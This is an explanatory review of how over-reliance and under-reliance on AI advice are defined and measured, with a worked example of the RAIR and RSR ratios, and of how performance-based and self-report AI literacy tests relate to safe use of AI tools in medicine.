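# Over-reliance and limited user skill with AI tools: how competence is measured and what it means for safe use in medicine

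## What over-reliance and under-reliance are, and how they are measured

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting wrong advice from an AI system. Under-reliance means rejecting or failing to use advice that is right. Researchers use the term appropriate reliance when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. These terms apply whenever a machine advises and a person decides. The machine may be software that marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram, a cockpit alarm, or a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), a model that learns from text and answers in text.

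Over-reliance and under-reliance affect patients differently. A doctor who drops a correct diagnosis because the software disagreed harms a patient she would have treated properly without it. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning leaves the patient no worse off than without the software, which makes the mistake easy to overlook. Patients can make both errors too, since people without medical training also use symptom checkers and screening tools, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a tool's accuracy alone how well people will do with it. They have to observe people using it and count both kinds of error.

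### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The research began with aircraft, before chatbots existed. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, and the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues ran the founding experiment on it in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers warned this half that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

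The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events in the session, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that had no prompt, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions; only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported the published study's results as percentages. Students missed 41% of the events without a prompt when they had the aid and 3% when they didn't, and they followed 65% of the wrong instructions.

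The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it, but the aid also created errors that had no equivalent without it. The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, which they put at about 82% when the true figure was 94%.

Trained pilots were not obviously better. Aviation Today also described a simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots later answered on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

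Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In their experiments, participants chose whether to have their pay depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list algorithm aversion as a cause of under-reliance, along with overconfidence in one's own ability and a general unease with machines.

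Over-reliance and under-reliance are tendencies, so they are hard to identify from a single decision. A radiologist who signs off on a wrong AI reading may have deferred to the software, or she might have made the same mistake without it. Much of the work on measurement has been an attempt to tell these two cases apart.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

For years, most studies simply asked people whether they trusted the system, which is the easiest approach. Trust is usually defined as an attitude, the belief that the system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what a person does with the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that either can occur without the other. A bank client may distrust an adviser but still take the advice because it seems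 the best option available, or trust the adviser but reject the advice on one occasion because it seems mistaken.

Their own experiment shows that people's reliance on AI can differ even when their trust in it is nearly the same. Two hundred people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that sorts items into two groups. All of them saw the classifier's verdict, and half also saw the words behind it highlighted. Average trust was practically the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. But when participants had started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 29.6% of cases without the highlighted words and 38.9% with them. That difference only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), so it deserves some caution.

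Newer work finds a loose link between how much people say they rely on an AI system and how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the two correlated at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The correlation is with following advice in general, whether right or wrong. Some chatbot studies still measure only attitudes. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared an LLM chat interface with a graphical dashboard for industrial tasks, measured participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks. This is a measure of intention, used because only the chat interface used AI and the comparison offered no common recommendation to accept or refuse.

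Better questionnaires would not fix this, because a trust rating is one number for the whole system, and whether reliance is appropriate depends on the individual case. High trust in a tool that is right 95 times in 100 is reasonable, but it does not show what the user does in the other five cases.

### The two-step experiment

To see what the advice changed, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without it. The standard design comes from older research on how people take advice from other people, where it is called the judge-advisor system. The participant answers a case, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. The researchers know the correct answer and use it to mark the participant's first answer, the AI's answer and the participant's final answer.

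Each of the three can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, matched the names that three schools of research give these outcomes. The last column of the table shows the counts for an example below.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases in the example |
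|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance | 8 |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance | 12 |
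| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance | 4 |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance | 60 |

Under the traditional view, a wrong final answer after wrong advice counts as over-reliance, whatever the person's first answer (the first column) was. Casolin and colleagues regard this as the view's main flaw, because without a first answer researchers cannot separate the effect of the advice from what would have happened anyway. For example, the top and fifth rows have the same label, although the AI confirmed an existing mistake in the top row and caused one in the fifth.

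The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, keeps only the four rows in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ in correctness. They drop the other rows for two reasons. If the person and the AI gave the same answer and the person kept it, nobody can tell whose judgment the person was relying on. If both were wrong and the person ended up right, that looks more like collaboration than reliance.

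The dominance view, from Federico Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, keeps all eight rows and sorts them by whether the outcome was good or bad. Its term "beneficial over-reliance" means what most people would call taking good advice.

Researchers then turn the rows into measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Neither takes account of whether the AI was right. The two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced do. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right:

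$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{all cases with the person first wrong and the AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person kept the right answer}}{\text{all cases with the person first right and the AI wrong}}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR means under-reliance, and a low RSR means over-reliance. A person who scores 1 on both follows all the good advice and none of the bad advice.

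### A worked example

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer the same yes-or-no question for 100 patients. Both are right in 60 cases, only the doctor in 10, only the AI in 20, and neither in 10. The doctor alone scores 70% and the AI alone scores 80%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 90%, because both are wrong in the remaining 10 cases.

Now the doctor sees the AI's advice. She switches to the right answer in 12 of the 20 cases in which only the AI was right, so RAIR is 12/20, or 0.6. She keeps her answer in 6 of the 10 cases in which only she was right, so RSR is also 0.6. If she changes nothing when the AI agrees with her, her final score is 60 + 12 + 6, or 78%.

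The AI raised her score by eight points, but she would have scored higher by copying its answer every time. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when the human and AI together outperform either one alone, so hers does not qualify. Of her 22 errors, four came from over-reliance (she abandoned a correct answer), eight from under-reliance (she rejected the AI's correct answer), and ten from cases that neither she nor the AI could solve.

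Her score is 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR. Improving RAIR raises her score twice as much as improving RSR by the same amount, because there are twice as many cases in which the AI could correct her as cases in which it could mislead her. With RSR at 0.6, she needs a RAIR above 0.7 to score higher than the AI. If the doctor had been better than the AI, RSR would have had the larger weight. Whether over-reliance or under-reliance is the bigger problem in a clinic therefore depends on whether the doctor or the AI is better at the task to begin with, and a study with a weak AI can give the opposite impression from a study with a strong one.

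The cruder measures, agreement fraction and switch fraction, can be identical for doctors who rely on AI very differently. The doctor in this example ends up agreeing with the AI in 86 cases, an agreement fraction of 86%, and switches in 16 of 30 disagreements, a switch fraction of 53%. A second doctor could have the same two fractions but accept the AI's right answer in only 8 of the 20 cases where she was wrong, and give up her own right answer in 8 of the 10 cases where the AI was wrong. Her final score would be 70%, the same as without AI. Of the reliance measures, only RAIR (0.4 for the second doctor) and RSR (0.2) distinguish her from the first.

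Under the dominance view, the same counts give two odds ratios. The first, called "detrimental algorithmic aversion", divides the odds of wrongly sticking to one's own answer by the odds of rightly switching. For the first doctor this is (8/92) ÷ (12/88), or 0.64, and a value below 1 means that the AI's influence is good. The second, confusingly called "automation bias", divides the odds of giving up a right answer by the odds of keeping it. For the first doctor this is (4/96) ÷ (6/94), or 0.65, and a value above 1 means that the AI's influence is harmful. For the second doctor, the two ratios are 1.57 and 4.3.

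The "over-reliance rate" also depends on the definition used, even for the same doctor and patients. Under the traditional view, the first doctor followed wrong advice in 14 of the 20 cases in which the AI was wrong, or 70%. That count includes all ten cases that neither the doctor nor the AI got right. The appropriateness view excludes those ten, which gives 4 out of 10, or 40%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, gives a formula that divides by all initial disagreements, which makes the rate 4 out of 30, or 13%. Comparing over-reliance percentages across papers without checking the denominators is close to meaningless.

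### Following often and telling apart

RAIR and RSR need to be read together, because a person can maximize either one without any skill. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Someone who follows it at random in half of all disagreements can expect 0.5 on both. The expected sum is 1 whenever a person's choices don't depend on the quality of the advice, so the amount by which the sum exceeds 1 is a rough measure of how well the person can tell good advice from bad. The first doctor, with a sum of 1.2, has some of this ability, while the second, with 0.6, did worse than chance.

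This check casts some doubt on Schemmer and colleagues' conclusion that their control group, with an RSR of 71.9%, could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. With only two possible labels, anyone who did not keep a right answer must have switched to the AI's wrong one. So participants switched in 28.1% of cases when the AI was wrong and, by the RAIR figure above, in 29.6% when it was right. These nearly equal rates suggest that the group mostly kept its first answer, whatever the AI advised. With the highlighted words, the rates were 30.6% and 38.9%, which suggests some discrimination, though not much. But the participants had little basis for judging the advice. They scored about 55% unaided on a task where guessing gives 50%, and the researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI, 86% accurate in general, was right on exactly half.

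Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the same separation into a formal theory. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treat the ability to tell cases apart separately. They then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same task and information, and split the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell cases apart. This comparison matters because the 90% in the worked example may be unattainable. Doctors can learn to catch an AI's errors only if those errors follow a pattern they can notice. Otherwise, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it performs better than they do, and never if it performs worse.

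A rise in overall "appropriate reliance" can mislead for the same reason. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall score by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against interpreting the overall gain as an improvement in spotting errors.

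### What these measures miss

The largest group of errors in the worked example is the ten cases in which the doctor and the AI were both wrong, and neither ratio includes them. Excluding them is defensible because reliance cannot be inferred from agreement, but it leaves out a harm that matters in a clinic. A doctor who is half sure of a wrong diagnosis might order another test or ask a colleague, but if the software agrees with her, she may stop doubting the diagnosis and not check it. Her answer is wrong both before and after she sees the AI's, and only her confidence changes. Some studies collect confidence ratings at both steps, which would show this change, but RAIR and RSR do not use them.

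Coding answers as right or wrong also loses more information in medicine than in a task with two labels. When a patient could have any of a dozen conditions, a doctor and an AI can both be wrong in different ways, and the doctor can replace her own wrong answer with the AI's. The top row of the table combines this case with the one in which she kept her original answer.

The two-step experiment is also harder to apply to chatbots, because it assumes one piece of advice that a person can take or leave. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an LLM asked to choose between two options may argue for both, decline to recommend either, or recommend one with varying confidence. A user may accept the argument and reject the recommendation, and it is not clear whether that counts as reliance. Influence also builds up over a conversation, as early replies shape what the user asks next. The few studies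 of reliance on LLMs that they found had mostly avoided these problems by asking people to judge single factual statements as true or false. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also used single judgments, in this case whether a review was genuine. ChatGPT wrote explanations for the advice, but the advice itself was still a single label, so RAIR and RSR applied without change.

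Ibrahim and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much of the model's text the user keeps in the final version, how influence changes from turn to turn, and whether users click through to sources. They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that a user counts as over-reliant if she relied on the LLM and did not get the result she wanted. This outcome test looks risky for health, because a patient who follows sound advice and gets worse anyway would count as over-reliant, while one who follows bad advice and recovers would not.

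These measures also leave out how well users describe their case to the AI, which may be the largest gap for members of the public. In the two-step experiment, the researchers give the AI the case, but in a chat the user does. Someone who mentions chest pain but not that it spreads to the arm may receive advice that fits what they typed but is wrong for them. RAIR and RSR would record that the person followed wrong advice, but not that their incomplete description contributed to it. Tests of AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and judge AI systems, are meant to measure that kind of competence directly.

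Repeated use also complicates measurement, because most experiments treat each case as independent, while a doctor may use the same tool for years. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 lay people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms that fit all three. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. People's reliance became better calibrated over time with the balanced version, but the skewed version disrupted this calibration. After registering their plan, the researchers also noticed that repeated contact with the AI could shift people's first answers on a new case, before they saw any advice on it, so they added trial number to the analysis.

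The study had only 46 participants and a variable was added late, so the finding needs to be replicated before it is relied on. If users do absorb the habits of a biased tool, their first answers will come to resemble its advice, and more cases will count as agreements. Because both ratios exclude agreements, this kind of over-reliance would become harder to detect as it increased.

### Who took part in the studies

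Raees and Papangelis searched two databases, most recently in December 2025, for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. From 729 results they kept 22 studies. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view, so there is no agreed standard yet. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight under-reliance, an imbalance the reviewers criticise. In 20 studies, at least one experiment had participants answer before seeing the advice. This is now the normal design, but it is an unusual way to work, and the results may not carry over to a clinic where the software's output appears together with the image.

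Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do small online jobs). Only two tested people with expertise in the task or in AI. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of using a real one. The tasks included spotting fake hotel reviews, naming birds, planning trips and solving mazes. Three studies had medical tasks, and in two of those, crowd workers chose the drugs.

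It is hard to predict how this affects the results. Doctors know more, so they should catch more wrong advice, but they may also be quicker to reject correct advice. The stakes also differ, since Schemmer and colleagues paid participants an extra 12 cents for each correct answer, while a doctor's mistake affects a patient. The definitions and ratios apply well enough to medicine, at least where the AI gives one clear answer. The percentages from these experiments probably don't, so they have to be measured again in studies of doctors.

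## Testing AI literacy: what people say they can do and what they can do

Many researchers who test AI literacy start from a 2020 definition by Long and Magerko, which covers evaluating AI critically, working with it effectively and using it as a tool at home or at work.

The definition combines at least three skills. The first is knowing about AI, for example that an LLM produces text by predicting the next word. The second is operating a tool, which for a chatbot means giving it the relevant facts and asking again when the reply misses the point. The third is judging output, which means noticing when a particular answer is wrong. People can have one of these skills without the others, and existing instruments cover them very unevenly.

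### Self-report scales

The easiest method is a self-report scale, on which people rate their own competence. The AI Literacy Scale (AILS) covers awareness, usage, evaluation and ethics. The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) adds psychological competencies, such as regulating one's emotions and recognising attempts at persuasion. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked teachers in Taiwan to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with a typical self-report statement, "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks".

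Answers like these measure confidence but can't show whether it is justified. Performance-based tests, which have right and wrong answers or tasks that researchers can score, used to be rare. A 2024 review by Lintner found only three, compared with 13 self-report instruments. In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) said they knew of none for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and presented their own, the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT).

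### How the GLAT questions were written

Two researchers read 19 documents, including journal articles, UNESCO reports and teaching material from AI companies, and listed 25 concepts a user ought to know in four groups: knowing and understanding, using and applying, evaluating and creating, and ethics. Three specialists in generative AI checked the list. The team then wrote a four-option multiple-choice question for each concept, basing the wrong options on common misconceptions. A panel of experts in AI, educational psychology and testing reviewed the drafts.

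In one question, an AI tool has summarised a research paper on screen time and children's attention, and the student chooses what to do next. The correct answer is to compare the summary with the original paper. The other options are to accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, or have a second AI tool summarise the paper. Other questions are more technical, such as what a "token" is (a word or part of a word that the model processes as one unit).

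In a trial with 200 university students, 72% answered the screen-time question correctly and 57% knew what a token was. Jin and colleagues dropped five of the 25 questions because strong and weak students did too similarly on them. On average, 67% of students answered each of the remaining 20 correctly, so the test is fairly easy. The hardest of these was about how an LLM generates text. It was answered correctly by 27% of students, when guessing would give 25%. One wrong option, that the model summarises large volumes of web content, is an understandable mistake.

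The same students rated the test's relevance, breadth and clarity between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence that the test covers the right material, and they count for less than the expert review, because people who are still learning a subject can't easily tell what a test of it leaves out.

A second sample of 355 students then took the 20-question version. Its reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.80. Alpha reflects how consistently the questions rank the same people. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and the usual minimum is 0.7.

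### Item response theory

A simple count of right answers treats all questions as equal. Item response theory instead estimates a person's ability and each question's properties together, from the whole pattern of answers. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a person answers a given question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here θ is the person's ability, on a scale where 0 is the group average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which someone has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point.

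On a question with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.5, the exponent for a person at θ = −1 is 0.75, so her chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + 2.12), or about 32%. For a person at θ = 0, the exponent is −0.75 and the chance is about 68%. If *a* were 0.3, their chances would be 46% and 54%, and the question would barely distinguish between them.

GLAT uses this two-parameter model. Jin and colleagues also tried the simpler Rasch model, which assumes that all questions discriminate equally, but it fitted clearly worse (p < 0.001). A three-parameter model, which adds a minimum chance of guessing correctly, did not fit significantly better (p = 0.247). This is a little surprising for a test with four options per question. If guessing set a minimum chance of 25%, the person at θ = −1 in the example would have a 49% chance of a right answer instead of 32%.

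The theory can also be used to find where a test measures most precisely. In the two-parameter model, a question contributes information equal to *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is highest when the person has an even chance of getting it right. The example question contributes 0.56 for someone at θ = −0.5 but only 0.05 for someone at θ = 2, who will almost certainly answer it correctly. The total information from the 20 GLAT questions peaks at 5.31, at θ = −0.8. GLAT is therefore most precise for people somewhat below average and less precise for skilled people.

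The standard error is one divided by the square root of the information, or 0.43 where the information peaks. Even there, a 95% interval extends about 0.85 standard deviations either way. The test is precise enough to identify people who are well behind and need help, as Jin and colleagues intended. It is too imprecise to rank two people of similar ability, and an employer can judge a high scorer's ability only roughly.

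### GLAT and self-report as predictors

To test whether the score relates to what people do, Jin and colleagues recruited a third sample of 83 students with medical, nursing or other healthcare backgrounds. The students took GLAT, a self-report scale called the ChatGPT Literacy Scale, and a short test of how well they read charts. They then studied three charts of how nurses had moved, talked and divided their time in a simulated ward, wrote 100 words about the charts and answered six questions. Finally, they repeated the task on new data with help from a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

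The analysis used all the other measures together to predict the score with AI:

| Predictor | Change in AI-assisted score, in standard deviations, per standard deviation of the predictor | p |
|---|---|---|
| GLAT | +0.22 | 0.040 |
| ChatGPT Literacy Scale (self-report) | −0.16 | 0.118 |
| Chart-reading test | +0.32 | 0.004 |
| Score on the same task without AI | +0.10 | 0.367 |

The performance-based test predicted the result, but the self-report scale did not. If anything, students who rated themselves higher did slightly worse, although that could be chance. Knowledge of the subject, here reading charts, mattered at least as much as knowledge of AI.

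This is the best evidence in GLAT's favour, but it is weak. With 83 students, the 95% interval for the GLAT effect runs from about 0.01 to 0.43, so the true effect could be close to zero. The students' final answers also don't show why those with higher GLAT scores did better. They may have asked better questions or caught the chatbot's mistakes, or they may simply have read more carefully. The study did not record how often the chatbot was wrong or what the students did when it was.

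### Newer performance-based tests

Test length is a practical obstacle, especially for people at work. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*, cut an existing 28-question test, which took about 12 minutes, to ten questions that take under five minutes. They chose the questions using answers from a random half of 1,465 university students in Germany, the UK and the US, and checked the result on the other half.

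Scores on the short and long versions correlated at 0.91, but this figure is inflated because the short version's ten questions are also part of the long one. Alpha fell from 0.74 to 0.61, and at 0.61 a single person's score has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 standard deviations either way. Hornberger and colleagues recommend the short test only for comparing groups and advise against using it for certification or selection. A hospital could use it to see whether a training day raised its staff's average score, but not to decide which doctors are ready to use a tool. Nearly all the questions concern what AI is, how it works and how people should use it, so the test measures knowledge and barely measures the other two skills.

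Students are also an unusual group. Of these tests, the one by Klein-Avraham, Ston and colleagues (2026) comes closest to testing the general public. In *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge*, they gave 26 questions to 800 adult internet users in Israel. They distinguish knowing what AI is, knowing how people operate it, and knowing what characterises its output and how that output is produced, which they call epistemic knowledge. Each type applies to the technology, the user and society. People's trust in generative AI was related to their epistemic knowledge and to what they knew about AI in society, which suggests that a single total score would hide the knowledge most relevant to trust. However, a person may understand AI output in general and still be unable to find the mistake in a given answer.

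Zhang and colleagues' study of teachers is the most direct comparison of claimed and demonstrated skill, because it based both measures on the same framework. In February 2025, 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan rated themselves on 15 statements and answered 25 multiple-choice questions set in classroom situations. In one question, teachers chose which of four chatbot tasks called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes the output more varied. The right answer was brainstorming costume designs for a video game. After dropping items that worked badly, the researchers kept 13 statements and 18 questions.

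The correlations between self-ratings and test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Even at the highest correlation, self-ratings account for only about 6% of the differences in test scores. Measurement error lowers correlations, but correcting for it would raise the highest figure only to about 0.3. Some teachers overestimated their knowledge and others underestimated it, so lowering everyone's self-rating would not correct the errors. A statistical analysis placed 43 teachers in a group with high self-ratings and low scores, and 59 in a group with low self-ratings and near-average scores.

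The study leaves unclear whether earlier AI courses made teachers better at judging their own abilities, because its results and discussion sections contradict each other. Only teachers who had taken some AI literacy training overestimated themselves according to the results section, but the discussion section reports that they did so less than the other teachers.

Zhang and colleagues also criticise GLAT, arguing that its questions about tokens or retrieval-augmented generation (a method that looks up documents and passes them to the model) may measure familiarity with jargon, and that a teacher can use AI well without knowing either term. The objection applies equally to doctors and patients. Some of GLAT's questions are also becoming outdated. The expected answer to one is that an LLM is unlikely to summarise the latest financial trends accurately because its training data end at some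 date. Many chatbots now search the web, so a well-informed user might reasonably hesitate to choose that answer. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the test will need regular updates.

### How people misjudge their own work with AI

Judging one's own performance is also a skill, and it matters for safety because people look for a second opinion when they think they may be wrong. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the US 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had a GPT-4o chat window beside the problems and had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer and estimated at the end how many problems they had solved.

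Participants using GPT-4o solved 12.98 problems on average, compared with 9.45 for a large sample from an earlier study who worked without AI. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65, so participants gained from the tool but scored slightly below it. On average, they believed they had solved 16.50. Without AI, weak performers usually overestimate themselves and strong ones underestimate themselves, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. In this study, even the 22 best performers, who all solved 16, overestimated their score, putting it at 17.68 on average.

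Part of the explanation may be that participants misjudged the chatbot. Asked afterwards how many problems the AI would have solved alone, they guessed 17.7 on average, about four more than it did. They seem to have overrated the tool and then counted its supposed success as their own. General AI literacy would not have corrected this, because they needed to know how good this particular model was at this kind of puzzle. The size of the error is also specific to 2024, because a much stronger model would solve more of the problems. The same guess of 16 or 17 could then be about right even if users were no better at judging the model.

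Participants' confidence in single answers is more relevant to reliance. Most had some sense of when they were wrong, but it was weak. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues summarised this by calculating the probability that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a wrong one. The average was 0.62, where 0.5 means that confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. For 36 of the 246 participants, the result was no better than chance.

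The participants also completed SNAIL, a 31-item self-report scale of AI literacy. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more (r = 0.21) but did not solve more problems (r = −0.06). None of the scale's three parts was related to how well participants' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. According to the paper's summary, higher AI literacy went with less accurate self-assessment. Since SNAIL is a self-rating, a safer reading is that people who think highly of their knowledge of AI also think highly of their results with it. A study that used GLAT instead might find something different.

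A second experiment with 452 people found the same pattern. It had its own group without AI and offered participants money for accurate self-assessment. Most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per problem, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

People do not always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on learning with LLM assistants, 704 people predicted their results on a six-question final test. On average, every group underestimated its results, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and by 0.53 in the group that had only the AI. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. The task and the timing of the question evidently matter, so Fernandes and colleagues' figure of three to four points out of 20 should not be generalized to all settings. *A Scoping Review of the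 Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that several studies link reliance on AI to inflated estimates of one's own knowledge, but it describes the declines in judgment as small to moderate.

People also underestimate how much they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks but used it for 47%. For easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%, and the researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort on these. Surveys are often the simplest way to find out how often clinic staff consult a chatbot, but they may underestimate use.

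### Ability alone and ability with AI

People take GLAT and similar tests alone, and working with AI may be a separate skill. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) examined this by applying an extended form of item response theory to the answers of 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They estimated two abilities for each person instead of a single ability θ, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and adjusted for the difficulty of each problem.

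A statistical model with two separate abilities predicted the answers better than a model with only one, which is evidence that the two abilities are distinct. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) restates this result and gives the margin as about five standard errors. People who were good alone still did best overall with AI, but those who were weaker gained most from it. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, raised it by 23.

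Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and thinks, correlated with skill at using AI. It predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone, which is evidence that it isn't just a proxy for general intelligence. Riedl and Weidmann interpret this to mean that people with this ability infer what information the AI has and lacks, and adapt their messages accordingly. They also found that a user's attention to the AI's perspective varied during the work, and that the quality of the replies varied with it. The finding is a correlation from puzzles, so teaching people to take the chatbot's perspective might not help them. But it fits the example of the patient who mentions her chest pain and leaves out the pain in her arm because she doesn't realise the chatbot needs that information.

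*ChatBench*, a dataset published by Microsoft, turns 396 questions from a standard test for AI models into conversations in which a person discusses the question with one of two LLMs before answering. The researchers concluded from 7,336 such conversations that the model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of a user working with it. Neither the person's solo score nor the model's is therefore a substitute for testing the two together.

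### Skill in real chat logs

Laboratory tasks are artificial, but companies that run chatbots can study what users actually type. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, did this in its *AI Fluency Index* (2026). It counted behaviours it regards as signs of skill, such as stating a goal, giving examples, pointing out missing context and questioning the chatbot's reasoning. It then compared conversations in which users refined the first reply with those in which they did not.

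Conversations in which users refined Claude's replies contained an average of 2.67 other signs of skill, compared with 1.33 in those without refinement. Users who refined replies were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the same gap as 14.7 percentage points. Together, the two figures imply that users questioned the reasoning in about 3% of conversations without refinement and about 18% of those with it, so such questioning was uncommon even when users refined replies.

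Anthropic cautions that this is a correlation. It may arise partly because a user who sends six messages has more chances to display any behaviour than a user who sends one.

The more worrying result concerns the 12.3% of conversations in which Claude produced a finished product, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The news site The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors* that users in these conversations gave more precise instructions but were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or question the reasoning (3.1). If polish discourages checking, a neatly formatted discharge letter could be riskier than a rough draft with the same mistake. But users may also have tested the code or proofread the document outside the chat, which the chat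 logs would not show.

The logs are also limited as a measure of reliance because nobody marked Claude's replies as right or wrong. A user who challenged a correct answer got the same credit as one who caught an error, so the index can't distinguish good judgment from blanket distrust.

### Does a high score predict appropriate reliance?

None of these studies calculated relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR), so there is no direct answer, but the content of each instrument gives some idea of what to expect.

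| Instrument | Method | Knowing about AI | Operating a tool | Judging output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS | self-report | self-rated | self-rated | self-rated |
| MAILS | self-report | self-rated | self-rated | partly, as resistance to persuasion |
| GLAT | 20 multiple-choice questions | 13 questions, including 5 on ethics | 3 questions | 4 questions, mostly on when to check |
| AILIT-S | 10 multiple-choice questions | yes | no | no |
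| Klein-Avraham and colleagues | 26-item test | yes | knowledge of how people use AI | knowledge of what AI output is like |
| Zhang and colleagues | 18 scenario questions | yes | in scenarios | in scenarios |
| Fernandes and colleagues | logic problems with a chatbot | no | yes, within the total score | through confidence in each answer |
| Riedl and Weidmann | problems with and without AI | no | yes, within one ability | yes, within the same ability |
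| AI Fluency Index | chat logs | no | yes | only what users type |

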